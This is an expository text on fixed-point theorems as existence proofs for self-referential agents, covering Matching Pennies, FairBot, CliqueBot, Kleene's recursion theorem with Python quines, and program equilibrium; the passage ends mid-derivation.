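# Fixed-point theorems as proofs that self-referential agents can exist

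## What it means for a self-referential agent specification to be satisfiable

A self-referential agent is one whose description mentions the agent itself. It may read its own source code, act on what can be proved about its behaviour, or choose a best reply to opponents who are reasoning about its choice. Game theorists, logicians and computer scientists usually describe such agents by a specification, which lists the conditions the agent must meet without giving instructions for building it. Such a list can contradict itself, and the contradiction is easy to miss when the conditions refer back to the agent. Fixed-point theorems are the standard way to rule this out. They guarantee, under stated assumptions, that some object x satisfies x = F(x) for a function F, and many self-referential descriptions can be written as an equation of that form.

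### Two programs that predict each other

Matching Pennies is a game for two players, each of whom shows heads or tails. Player 1 wins a dollar if the coins match, and player 2 wins a dollar if they differ. Suppose that the players are computer programs, and that a designer requires the following of the pair:

1. Each program is deterministic, so that the same input always leads to the same output.
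2. Each receives the other's complete source code and halts with "heads" or "tails".
3. Each correctly predicts the other's choice before it makes its own.
4. Each makes the choice that wins against the choice it has predicted.

No pair of deterministic programs meets the four conditions, even though each player has the other's full text. The conditions require both players to win, but player 1 wins only if the coins match and player 2 wins only if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows the contradiction by going through player 1's two options. If player 1 plays heads, player 2 predicts heads and plays tails, so player 1 predicts tails and must play tails instead. If player 1 plays tails, player 2 predicts tails and plays heads, so player 1 predicts heads and must play heads instead.

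The argument does not depend on speed or memory, so faster computers do not help. It also does not determine which condition a real pair of programs will break. If each program runs the other's code to predict its output, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever halts. If one of them stops simulating after a million steps and guesses, it halts, but its prediction may be wrong. One-sided prediction avoids this difficulty because a program can run an opponent that always prints "heads", wait for the output and print "tails".

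Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, generalized from this kind of case to conclude that perfect rationality is, in one sense, an unattainable ideal. He supposed that the players are Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and that before play they exchange Gödel numbers, each a single number that encodes a machine's whole program. In a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, Binmore granted that a universal machine, which can run any program, can work out what the opposing machines will do. But he argued that no machine can predict its opponents' moves without error while it is itself one of the players.

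No machine can predict and play against *every* opponent. Whatever prediction routine a machine uses, some opponent can run that routine on itself and then do the opposite of the result, so the routine either never halts or predicts wrongly. The stronger claim that no machine can ever predict its opponent while playing is false. Consider a program that compares the opponent's text with its own, which it can obtain by quining, and predicts heads and plays heads if the texts agree. If the payoffs are changed so that both players win when the coins match, and the four conditions stay the same, two copies of this program meet every condition.

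Rummens and Cuypers draw a parallel distinction for physical universes. Even if an observer outside a universe can predict what happens in it, a subsystem embedded in that universe may not be able to. Binmore's machine is in the subsystem's position because its opponent responds partly to the machine's own move.

A specification that asks for less than perfect prediction can still be impossible to satisfy. In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young consider players who are uncertain of each other's payoffs and have to learn from experience. They found games in which perfectly rational players cannot learn to predict their opponents even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. The result applies only to particular games, and learning may succeed in many others.

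### What a contradictory specification proves

Philosophers have built serious arguments on specifications that nothing can meet. In the 1960s, Michael Scriven argued that some human choices are unpredictable in principle. He imagined a predictor who has perfect knowledge of the facts and laws and calculates without error, and an "avoider" whose dominant motive is to falsify any prediction of his choice. The avoider knows as much as the predictor, so he repeats the predictor's calculation, learns the predicted choice, and does something else.

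Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the avoider can both do enough calculation. The predictor must be able to finish the prediction; otherwise his failure shows only that this predictor was inadequate. The avoider must be able to finish duplicating the prediction. But the amount each needs depends on the amount the other does, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that any pair of amounts is enough for both. Suppose, for example, that each must do at least one step more than the other. If the predictor does x steps and the avoider y, then x ≥ y + 1 and y ≥ x + 1, so x ≥ x + 2, which no number satisfies.

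Lewis and Richardson also explain that the premise is easy to accept because it is easily confused with two true claims. For any given avoider, a predictor could in principle do enough calculation, and for any given predictor, an avoider could in principle do enough. It does not follow that both could do enough against each other. Removing all limits on calculation does not help. If either party finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the premise would be true, so if the premise is false, both calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson concluded that Scriven had refuted his own premise and had established nothing interesting about human beings.

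In ordinary logic, a contradiction entails every statement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* gives a short derivation due to the logician C. I. Lewis. Let A be "player 1 plays heads". The Matching Pennies specification implies both A and not-A. From A it follows that A or B, where B is any sentence, such as "player 1 is unbeatable at chess". Since not-A also holds, B must be true. The designer can therefore prove that the two programs are excellent and also that they are useless. No pair of programs satisfies the specification, so these theorems have no counterexample, but they also don't describe any actual programs.

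Some logicians reject the derivation. Paraconsistent logics give up the rule that leads from "A or B" and "not-A" to "B", so a contradiction does not entail everything. That may be reasonable for someone who has to reason from a faulty database or conflicting testimony. But changing the logic does not help someone who intends to build the players, because no program prints "heads" as its only output and also prints something else.

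### Satisfiable specifications and fixed points

A specification is satisfiable if at least one object of the stated kind meets it. The term comes from logic, where a statement is satisfiable if it is true in at least one structure (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Computability and Complexity*, 2004). One can prove that a specification is satisfiable by producing an example or by showing that one exists without producing it, and can refute this by deriving a contradiction from the specification.

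In first-order logic, the language in which mathematicians can formulate most of their claims, a refutation is a finite text, so a program that checks every possible text in turn will eventually find a refutation of any contradictory statement. Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no program can list all the satisfiable statements. A designer who has searched for a contradiction for a year and found none therefore still cannot conclude that there is none. Because there is no general test for satisfiability, the designer needs a theorem that fits the form of the specification.

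The theorem used to show that a self-referential specification can be satisfied is usually about fixed points. A fixed point of a function F is an object x with x = F(x). The function F(x) = 1 − x has exactly one fixed point, x = 1/2, if x can be any real number, but none if x can only be 0 or 1, because F turns each into the other. The function F(x) = x² has two fixed points, 0 and 1. When F returns a set of values, as when a player has several equally good replies, a fixed point is an x that belongs to F(x).

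Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) remark in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that strategies that depend on each other's output also often have several fixed points or none. If two players each cooperate exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rule, and it does not determine which occurs. If one player instead does the opposite of the other, who still copies, no outcome satisfies both rules, as in Matching Pennies.

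Proving that a solution is unique also doesn't prove that one exists. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) defines an equilibrium for players who know each other's strategies and whose opponents would have foreseen it if they had decided differently. This equilibrium is unique when it exists, but its existence has to be checked for each game.

### The vocabulary of programs and games

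A program is a finite string of symbols, so another program can treat its source code as data and take it as input, just as it would take a number. Alan Turing's universal machine depends on this. Given the text of program i and an input w, it returns whatever program i would return on w. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies games in which each agent reads the other's source code as a string of text and then acts.

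A total program halts on every input, while a partial one may run forever on some. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program halts on that input. Requiring an agent to halt and act is therefore a substantive condition in a specification, and often the hardest to meet.

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A program can check a proof line by line. It can also search for proofs by generating strings in order and checking each one. The agents of Critch and colleagues do this up to a set length.

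A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. An oracle is an outside source that answers questions of a fixed kind in a single step, which may include questions that no program could answer. An oracle machine is a program that may consult an oracle.

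### Existence is relative to a class of objects

Whether a self-referential agent specification can be satisfied depends on which agents are allowed, just as the equation x = 1 − x has a solution among the real numbers but none in the set {0, 1}. For example, no two deterministic programs can play Matching Pennies while perfectly predicting each other. If mixed strategies are allowed, there is a solution in which each player shows heads with probability 1/2, but "predicting" the opponent then means knowing its probabilities rather than which side the coin will show.

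Only the right kind of oracle helps. A halting oracle, which reports whether any ordinary program will halt, would let each player predict an ordinary program, but a player that consults the oracle is no longer an ordinary program. As Fallenstein and colleagues point out, a machine with a halting oracle cannot in general predict another such machine. A stronger oracle could cover these machines, but it would not cover the machines that consult it. In Matching Pennies, neither oracle would help, because the case analysis applies to any two deterministic players, whatever information they have.

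Enlarging the class of strategies adds candidates, but it can also make the conditions stricter, because a condition such as "no other strategy does better" refers to every member of the class. Even a large class may therefore contain no solution. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) gives an example with computationally limited agents. Each player commits in advance to an endless sequence of actions that, after some finite opening, repeats a block of fixed length. The payoff is the long-run average, and the length of the block represents the player's computing power.

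If the two blocks have the same length, player 1 in Matching Pennies could win every round by copying player 2's block, and player 2 could win every round by playing the opposite of each move in player 1's block. At least one of them can therefore always gain by changing, so there is no equilibrium. If the lengths are n and n + 1, each position in one block meets each position in the other exactly once over n(n + 1) rounds, so only the proportion of heads in each block matters. If both players keep that proportion as near to one half as their blocks allow, the most either can gain by changing shrinks to zero as n grows. Li and Deng prove that players of growing and nearly equal power can reach an equilibrium of this limiting kind in every finite two-player game if and only if their block lengths, from some stage on, always differ.

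If players can also use shorter blocks than their power allows, they keep every old strategy and gain new ones, but the equilibrium in Matching Pennies disappears. The stronger player can shorten its block to the weaker player's length and win every round, but the weaker player can always find a better reply to that.

The class of agents also determines how much an existence proof helps someone who wants to build the agent. A proof about abstract strategies gives probabilities but no machine that produces them. A proof about oracle machines gives a program, but the program relies on an oracle that may be impossible to compute. Only a proof about ordinary programs gives something that a computer could run, and even that may be too slow to use.

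Self-reference enters these specifications in three ways. An agent may refer to its own code. For example, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself needs its own text to compare with its opponent's. An agent may also refer to proofs about itself. Barasz and colleagues study a program that cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, so when it meets a copy of itself, it searches for a proof about its own behaviour. Finally, an agent may refer to its own probabilities, as when a machine consults an oracle about how likely it is to output 1 and its output depends on the answer. Texts, provable sentences and probabilities are very different objects, so a fixed-point theorem for one does not automatically carry over to the others.

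## Writing the specification as an equation and choosing a theorem

A designer who wants to prove that a self-referential agent can exist first has to turn an informal description into an equation. The wording often leaves several equations open, and they can have different solutions. The work goes in six steps:

1. Mark every place where the specification mentions the agent. Some mentions are indirect, as when a player's rule depends on an opponent whose own rule depends on the player.
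2. Decide whether each mention concerns the agent's text, a sentence about the agent, or the probability that the agent does something.
3. Name the space of candidates, such as all programs, all sentences of arithmetic, or all pairs of probabilities.
4. Write the map F. Put a candidate x wherever the specification mentions the agent; F(x) is then the agent that the specification calls for.
5. Look for a theorem about maps of this kind on this space, and check its conditions one at a time.
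6. State what kind of object the fixed point is, and in what sense it equals F(x).

### Four readings of one rule

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection; if only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose both players adopt the rule "cooperate if and only if my opponent does". Each player's choice then depends on the opponent's choice, which in turn depends on the player's own.

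A programmer might read the rule as an instruction to simulate: each program runs the opponent's program with its own source code as input and copies the output. The rule's mentions then refer to source code, the candidate solutions are programs, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. But when two of them play each other, neither halts, as with the mutual simulators in Matching Pennies.

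This happens even though the equation has solutions in which both players act. Each player's output must equal the other's, so the solutions are (C, C), (D, D) and (⊥, ⊥), where C means cooperate, D means defect and ⊥ means "no output". A computer running the code ends up with (⊥, ⊥), because it starts with no output and adds only what the code forces. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) illustrates the process with the recursive definition of the factorial, in which 0! = 1 and every later value comes from the one before. The process starts from a function that is undefined everywhere, and each application of the definition fills in one more value. When two players copy each other, repeated application never fills in a value.

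The rule can also be just a condition on outcomes, with nothing to run. The candidates are then the four pairs of actions. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) calls an outcome coherent if every player's action satisfies the condition that the player attached to it. The copying rule has two coherent outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If player 1 instead cooperates exactly when player 1 defects, no outcome is coherent. If player 1 cooperates exactly when both players cooperate, and player 2 defects exactly when both defect, three outcomes are coherent. If each player cooperates exactly when that same player cooperates, all four outcomes are coherent.

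Van der Hoek and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, since games can also have several Nash equilibria, or none if the players cannot randomize. Barasz and colleagues object that such a rule does not correspond to an algorithm, which would have to return one answer.

Their alternative is FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and □p means that these axioms prove p. Let a be the sentence "player 1 cooperates" and b the sentence "player 2 cooperates". For two FairBots the equations are a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, which together give a ↔ □□a. The candidate solutions are now sentences, and a sentence a is a solution if Peano arithmetic proves this equivalence.

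Any theorem is a solution, because if arithmetic proves a, it also proves □a and □□a. A sentence that arithmetic refutes is not a solution, because arithmetic would also have to prove that □□a is false. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The modal fixed-point theorem implies that any two solutions are provably equivalent when the unknown occurs only inside boxes, as it does here. Every solution is therefore a theorem, and both players cooperate.

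The designer still has to choose which action needs a proof. Critch and colleagues compare two programs that search all proofs of up to k characters. The first defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and two copies of it cooperate if k is large enough. The second cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and two copies of it defect. Both results surprise people. When Critch and colleagues presented the first program to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% guessed that its copies would defect. Most people who guess this assume that the search must regress forever, as it would if the programs simulated each other.

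Having agents act on proofs also changes the rule they follow. The forum post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes ContrarianBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates and otherwise cooperates. The rule "do the opposite of my copy" has no solution when written as an equivalence that doesn't mention proofs, but it has one when each copy acts on what it can prove. Both copies then find no proof and cooperate, so neither does the opposite of the other.

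FairBot can break its informal rule in the same way. To cooperate with ContrarianBot, it needs a proof that ContrarianBot cooperates, which means a proof that arithmetic does not prove FairBot's cooperation. Arithmetic cannot prove that any statement lacks a proof, not even, as Barasz and colleagues note, the statement that an unconditional defector cooperates. FairBot therefore defects. ContrarianBot finds no proof that FairBot cooperates, so it cooperates, and the two actions differ.

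In the last reading, x and y are the players' probabilities of cooperating, and each player matches the other's probability. The specification is then (x, y) = F(x, y), where F(x, y) = (y, x). F maps the unit square continuously to itself, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. But every pair with x = y is a fixed point, from certain defection to certain cooperation, so the guarantee is of little use for predicting whether the players will cooperate.

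A small change to FairBot leaves only one solution. The "ε-grounded" FairBot that Oesterheld discusses cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. The equations become x = ε + (1 − ε)y and y = ε + (1 − ε)x, and for any positive ε the only solution is x = y = 1. The simulation also ends now, because each level has probability ε of stopping it. With ε = 0.1 the chain has ten levels on average. The last program cooperates, and each program above it copies that result. The drawback is that an unconditional defector gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 3ε on average. As long as ε is at most 2/3, this is no better than mutual cooperation, which gives 3.

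### Matching the equation to a theorem

The kind of unknown narrows the choice of theorem, and the conditions on F narrow it further.

| Theorem | What one solves for | Conditions | Does the proof build the solution? | Is the solution unique? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleene's recursion theorem | A program that behaves like its own transform under F | F is computable and turns every program text into a program text | Yes | No |
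| Diagonal lemma | A sentence provably equivalent to a given statement about its own code number | The theory has enough arithmetic to describe substitution into formulas | Yes | Not in general |
| Modal fixed-point theorem | A formula of provability logic equivalent to F of itself | The unknown occurs only inside boxes | Yes | Yes, up to provable equivalence |
| Brouwer | A point with x = F(x), such as a list of probabilities | F is continuous and maps a non-empty, compact, convex set in finitely many dimensions to itself | No | Not in general |
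| Kakutani | A point x that belongs to the set F(x) | The space is as for Brouwer; each F(x) is non-empty and convex; F has a closed graph | No | Not in general |
| Knaster–Tarski | An element of a complete lattice (an ordered set in which every subset has a least upper and a greatest lower bound) | F preserves the order | It defines a least and a greatest solution; on a finite lattice, repeated application of F reaches them | Not in general |

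Kleene's theorem places few conditions on F, but it guarantees only that, for some code number n, programs n and F(n) compute the same function. The two numbers can differ, as in Higuchi's example F(n) = n + 1. The theorem even applies when F turns each program into one that runs it and prints the opposite answer, in which case the fixed point is a program that never answers.

This way out is unavailable if every player must halt with C or D. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* gives the general argument, which goes back to the mathematician William Lawvere. Let f(t, s) be the answer that player s on a list of players gives on input t, and let α be any map from the set of answers to itself. Define a new player g by g(t) = α(f(t, t)). If g is on the list as player s, then f(s, s) = α(f(s, s)), so f(s, s) is a fixed point of α. The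 map that swaps C and D has no fixed point, so the g it defines is not on the list. So no program that always halts can correctly evaluate every two-answer program that always halts.

For probabilities, the choice is usually between Brouwer's theorem and Kakutani's. Nash used both to prove that his equilibria exist. Kakutani's suits best replies directly because it lets F return a set of values, and a player may have several equally good replies. The Knaster–Tarski theorem needs no probabilities, only an order that F preserves. If D ranks below C, the theorem applies to the copying rule but not to the rule of doing the opposite, which reverses the order.

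A map that fails a theorem's conditions may still have a fixed point. In *Fixed Points in Epistemic Game Theory*, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler study "best-response sets", in which, roughly, every strategy is a best reply to some belief about the strategies in the other player's set. They describe these sets as the fixed points of a map that does not preserve order, so Knaster–Tarski does not apply. Yet every finite game has a non-empty best-response set, which can be found by repeatedly removing each strategy that does worse than some other strategy, possibly a mixed one, against every strategy the opponent has left.

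### An agent that needs two theorems

No single row of the table covers a specification that mentions the agent's text in one place and its probabilities in another. Fallenstein and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build players with this kind of specification. Each player chooses action 0 or 1, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Player i refers to an auxiliary program Eᵢ, which outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, where u(a) is the player's expected payoff from action a. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The player queries the oracle about whether the probability is above 1/2 and takes the answer as its action.

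The text is circular, because E₁ calls player 2's program, which refers to E₂, which calls player 1's program. Kleene's theorem shows that programs can refer to each other in this way. These programs also halt, because each player makes one call to the oracle and never runs Eᵢ itself. The fixed point is a finite text that is the same for every oracle.

That text does not yet determine what the players do. Determining this requires an oracle that answers correctly about machines that use the same oracle. The unknown is a list of probabilities, one for each question. In Matching Pennies, let x₁ and x₂ be the players' probabilities of showing heads, and let action 1 be heads. Then E₁ outputs 1 with probability x₂, and E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − x₁. A correct oracle makes player 1 show heads if x₂ is above 1/2 and tails if it is below. It makes player 2 show tails if x₁ is above 1/2 and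 heads if it is below. Only x₁ = x₂ = 1/2 is consistent with both rules.

At exactly 1/2 the oracle may answer either way with any probability, so F returns the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the proof therefore uses Kakutani's theorem rather than Brouwer's. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version because an oracle must answer questions about infinitely many machines. The fixed point is an oracle, but the proof gives no program for computing it.

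### Questions to put to an existence proof

1. Does the space contain the kind of agent that the description promised? FairBot with unlimited proof search is not a program in the usual sense, as Oesterheld points out, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary sentence has a proof. A version that can run needs a limit on proof length, and so a separate theorem.

2. Does F keep every candidate inside the space, and does the space have the right shape? In Matching Pennies without randomizing, best replies never leave the space, but the space is four separate points. It is not convex, so neither Brouwer's theorem nor Kakutani's applies.

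3. What does "equal" mean in x = F(x)? It may mean the same number, the same behaviour or provable equivalence. A proof of one does not establish the others.

4. Does the fixed point meet every condition in the specification, or only those that went into F? Mutual simulators satisfy their equation and never act. Equilibrium is another condition that needs its own argument. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving (2025)* therefore treats FairBot in two parts, first that two copies cooperate and then that neither player gains by submitting a different program.

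5. Does the proof produce the solution? If the specification has a parameter, such as the size of a payoff, does one method work for all its values? Higuchi shows that Kleene's theorem has a version in which a single computable function returns a suitable program for each value. The bare fact that every value has some solution would not imply this.

6. How many solutions are there, and does the intended behaviour occur in all of them? An existence proof for the bare copying rule does not show that the players cooperate.

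## Programs that contain their own source code: Kleene's recursion theorem

A program that compares its opponent's text with its own needs its own text as data. The programmer cannot paste the text in, because a program that contained a complete copy of itself and even one more character would be longer than itself. In the 1930s the logician Stephen Kleene showed that the program can instead contain instructions for rebuilding its text and follow them when it needs the text.

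### Two forms of the theorem

Let g(e, x) be any computable function, total or partial, whose first argument is the text of a program. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that there is a program e that, on every input x, returns g(e, x) if that value is defined and runs forever otherwise. A designer can therefore write g as though the agent received its own source code as an extra input, and some program will behave the same way when given only x.

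Hartley Rogers later proved a form of the theorem that looks more like the equation x = F(x). For every total computable function f that maps program texts to program texts, some program e behaves on every input like the program f(e). Fenner (2024) derives each form from the other in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*. To get Rogers's form from Kleene's, let g(e, x) be the result of computing f(e) and running that program on x. Kleene's theorem gives a program e that computes g(e, x) on every input x, so e behaves like f(e). To get Kleene's form from Rogers's, let f(e) be the text "on input x, compute g(e, x)". Rogers's theorem gives a program e that behaves like f(e), so e computes g(e, x).

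### The proof

Let A be a program that computes g. Fenner's proof builds e as follows:

1. Write a program F that takes the text of any program M and outputs the text of a new program, F(M). The new program's instructions are: "On input x, run M on the text of M and let r be the output. Then run A on (r, x)."
2. F halts on every M, because it only writes these instructions down and does not carry them out.
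3. Apply F to its own text, and let e be the output, so that e = F(F).
4. By step 1, with F in the place of M, the instructions of e are: "On input x, run F on the text of F and let r be the output. Then run A on (r, x)."
5. Running F on the text of F halts, by step 2, and outputs e, by step 3. So r = e.
6. On input x, then, e runs A on (e, x), which computes g(e, x).

The construction is not circular, because the text of e consists of the texts of F and A, which are both complete before e exists and do not refer to e.

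Kleene's own proof works by substitution, and Moss (2023), in *Algebra of Self-Expression*, presents it alongside a proof by self-application. Let s(p, q) be the text of a program that on input x runs p on (q, x), so that q is built in as p's first input. Let p be a program that on (q, x) computes g(s(q, q), x), and let e = s(p, p). On input x, e runs p on (p, x), which computes g(s(p, p), x) = g(e, x). The two constructions give different programs, and Moss mentions work by Neil Jones in which an algorithm that relies on the theorem performed differently depending on the construction.

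### A working quine and a template

A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own text. These two lines of Python are one:

```python
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The string s contains the text of the whole program, with the placeholder `%r` where the string itself should go. In the string, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single percent sign. The expression `s % s` replaces the placeholder with s in quotation marks. This substitution of a text into itself is the step s(p, p) of Kleene's proof.

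In *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, Moss builds a quine by self-application in a programming language with only two symbols, and gives a rough English version. The key instruction in the English version is "write the instructions to write what you see before it". Given any text, this instruction puts commands for writing that text in front of it. When the text is the instruction itself, the result is a list of commands for writing the instruction, with the instruction at the end. Anyone who follows this list writes down the instruction and then applies it to what is on the page, which produces the whole list again.

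Printing is only one thing a program can do with its text. The following program stores the text in a variable, `me`, and then uses it:

```python
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nprint(len(me))'
me = t % t
print(len(me))
```

The program prints 67, which is its length in characters if no line break follows the last line. To make any other program self-referential, a programmer writes it as if `me` already held the source code, replaces the last line with it, and copies it to the end of the string with every percent sign doubled. In Kleene's terms, the last line is g and the finished file is e.

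### Two programs that contain each other's code

Suppose two designers want to write different programs that cooperate only with each other. Neither can finish first, because each program has to be able to compute the other's text. Raymond Smullyan's double recursion theorem shows that such a pair exists. Let A and B be programs that take two program texts and an ordinary input. Then there are programs R and S such that, on every input x, R behaves like A on (R, S, x) and S behaves like B on (R, S, x).

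Fenner proves it with two programs, E and F, each of which takes a pair of programs (M, N) and writes a new program. E(M, N) is the program "On input x, run M on (M, N) and let r be the output. Run N on (M, N) and let s be the output. Then run A on (r, s, x)." F(M, N) is the same except that it ends by running B. Let R = E(E, F) and S = F(E, F). When R runs, M is E and N is F, so r is E(E, F), which is R, and s is F(E, F), which is S. S computes the same r and s when it runs.

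For the two designers, A is the rule "cooperate if x = s, otherwise defect" and B is "cooperate if x = r, otherwise defect", where x is the opponent's text. R and S then cooperate with each other and with no other program. The same proof covers three designers if it uses three text-writing programs that each take a triple.

### CliqueBot and program equilibrium

If there is only one text to recognise, the template is enough:

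```python
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\ndef play(opponent):\n    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"'
me = t % t
def play(opponent):
    return "C" if opponent == me else "D"
```

CliqueBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against every other program. The name comes from *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, which is another version of the paper by Barasz and colleagues. CliqueBot always halts because it only compares two strings.

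In one Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets 3 for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Two CliqueBots cooperate and get 2 each. If one player submits any other text, the remaining CliqueBot defects, so that player gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Both are less than 2, so the pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, make the same check for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. They also note that two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, so access to source code makes cooperation possible but doesn't rule out mutual defection.

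Several people found this program independently. According to LaVictoire and colleagues, R. Preston McAfee described it in 1984 in the language of recursion theory, and J. V. Howard wrote it in BASIC in 1988. Moshe Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players submit programs.

Tennenholtz also worked out which payoffs such equilibria can produce, a result of the kind game theorists call a folk theorem. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states it as two conditions. The players must be able to produce the payoffs by choosing mixed strategies independently, and each player must get at least their minimax payoff, which is the most they can get when all the others try to minimize it. In this Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, because the worst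 an opponent can do is defect, and the best reply to defection earns 1. The programs that achieve these equilibria resemble CliqueBot. If all the texts match, each program plays its assigned part, and if one player's text differs, the others punish that player.

For example, player 1 might cooperate 60% of the time while player 2 always cooperates. Player 1 then gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 on average, and player 2 gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. This is a bad deal for player 2, but any other program would earn at most 1. The arrangement holds as long as player 1 cooperates at least half the time, because below that player 2 averages less than 1. Caspar Oesterheld, a game theorist at Carnegie Mellon University, has mixed feelings about such results. In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), he pointed out that they allow a great many outcomes that are bad for someone.

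### Why exact comparison is fragile

A CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If one designer adds a space, or writes "if the texts differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", the two programs defect against each other and get 1 each instead of 2. The Python version above does not recognise a copy of itself with a line break at the end of the file, which many text editors add automatically. The players therefore have to agree on an exact text in advance, and if they can do that, they have already overcome much of the difficulty of cooperating.

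A designer could give the program a list of acceptable opponents. LaVictoire and colleagues object that the people writing two cooperating programs would still have to anticipate each other. Looser tests of the opponent's code are easy to abuse. Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched it for a particular word. The winner, as he remembered it, contained such words and defected anyway. CliqueBot is safe from this trick because any program that passes its test must itself be CliqueBot.

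It would be better to judge the opponent's program by what it does. Language models can now partly predict this by reading the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had them predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right about 87.6% of the original programs, and about 84.2% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Its accuracy therefore depended little on the names, but it still misjudged almost one in six of the renamed programs, and an opponent could look for programs that it misjudges. An agent could instead run the opponent's program, but that brings back the problem of halting.

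### Fixed points that never halt

The program that Kleene's theorem guarantees may never halt. Let f turn each program e into the program "run e on the input and add 1 to the result". This f is total because it only writes the new program and doesn't run it, so by Rogers's form some e behaves like f(e). If e returned a number n on some input, f(e) would return n + 1 on that input, and n would have to equal n + 1. So e and f(e) behave alike only in that both run forever on every input.

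The construction can also produce a program that never halts, even when other solutions halt. One of Fenner's exercises concerns a machine R whose only instruction is "run R on the input". Read as an equation, this requires only that R behave like itself, so every program is a solution, including those that halt at once. But the program the proof constructs rebuilds its own text and runs it, which rebuilds the text again, and so on forever.

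A program that computes the factorial of n by running itself on n − 1, and stops at 0, halts because each call lowers the input and a whole number cannot go down forever. The recursion theorem does not provide this argument, so a designer who wants a self-referential agent to act has to find a quantity that falls with each call, or another reason the calls must end.

Two agents that simulate each other never halt, because nothing decreases from one nested simulation to the next. Duclaux and colleagues avoid this by fixing a "mutually halting" set of programs in advance, in which every program halts when given the text of any other or of itself. Whether a program can belong depends on what else is in the set. For example, a set might contain four programs: CliqueBot, one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and one that simulates its opponent and copies the result. Every pairing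 of these halts except the simulator with its own copy. Excluding the simulator makes the set mutually halting, but it also removes the only program that responds to its opponent's behaviour.

### Simulation that ends by chance

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed the simulator by adding a random draw that makes the process end. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates without simulating with probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the resulting action. Kleene's theorem supplies the source code that the program passes to its opponent.

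When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another unless its draw stops the chain. The chain reaches n simulations only if n draws in a row fail to stop it, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. This probability shrinks to zero as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. The expected number of simulations is the sum of these probabilities over n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is (1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 0.05 it is 19, or 20 programs including the one the player submitted. A chain can be any length, but only about 6 in 1,000 reach 100 simulations.

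The random draw lowers the program's average payoff against an opponent that always defects. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε, which gets 0 under the payoffs above, and otherwise copies the defection and gets 1. Its average payoff is 1 − ε, or 0.95 when ε = 0.05, compared with 1 for simply defecting. Lowering ε to 0.01 cuts the loss to 0.01 but raises the average number of simulations to 99.

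Two copies are an equilibrium if ε is less than 1/2. In this game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the opponent 2. A player who cooperates with probability x against an opponent who cooperates with probability y therefore gets 1 − x + 2y on average. Suppose that player 2 switches to some other program, which halts and cooperates with probability q. It receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game, so it cannot behave well only when someone is simulating it. Player 1's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and player 2 gets

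1 − q + 2(ε + (1 − ε)q) = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

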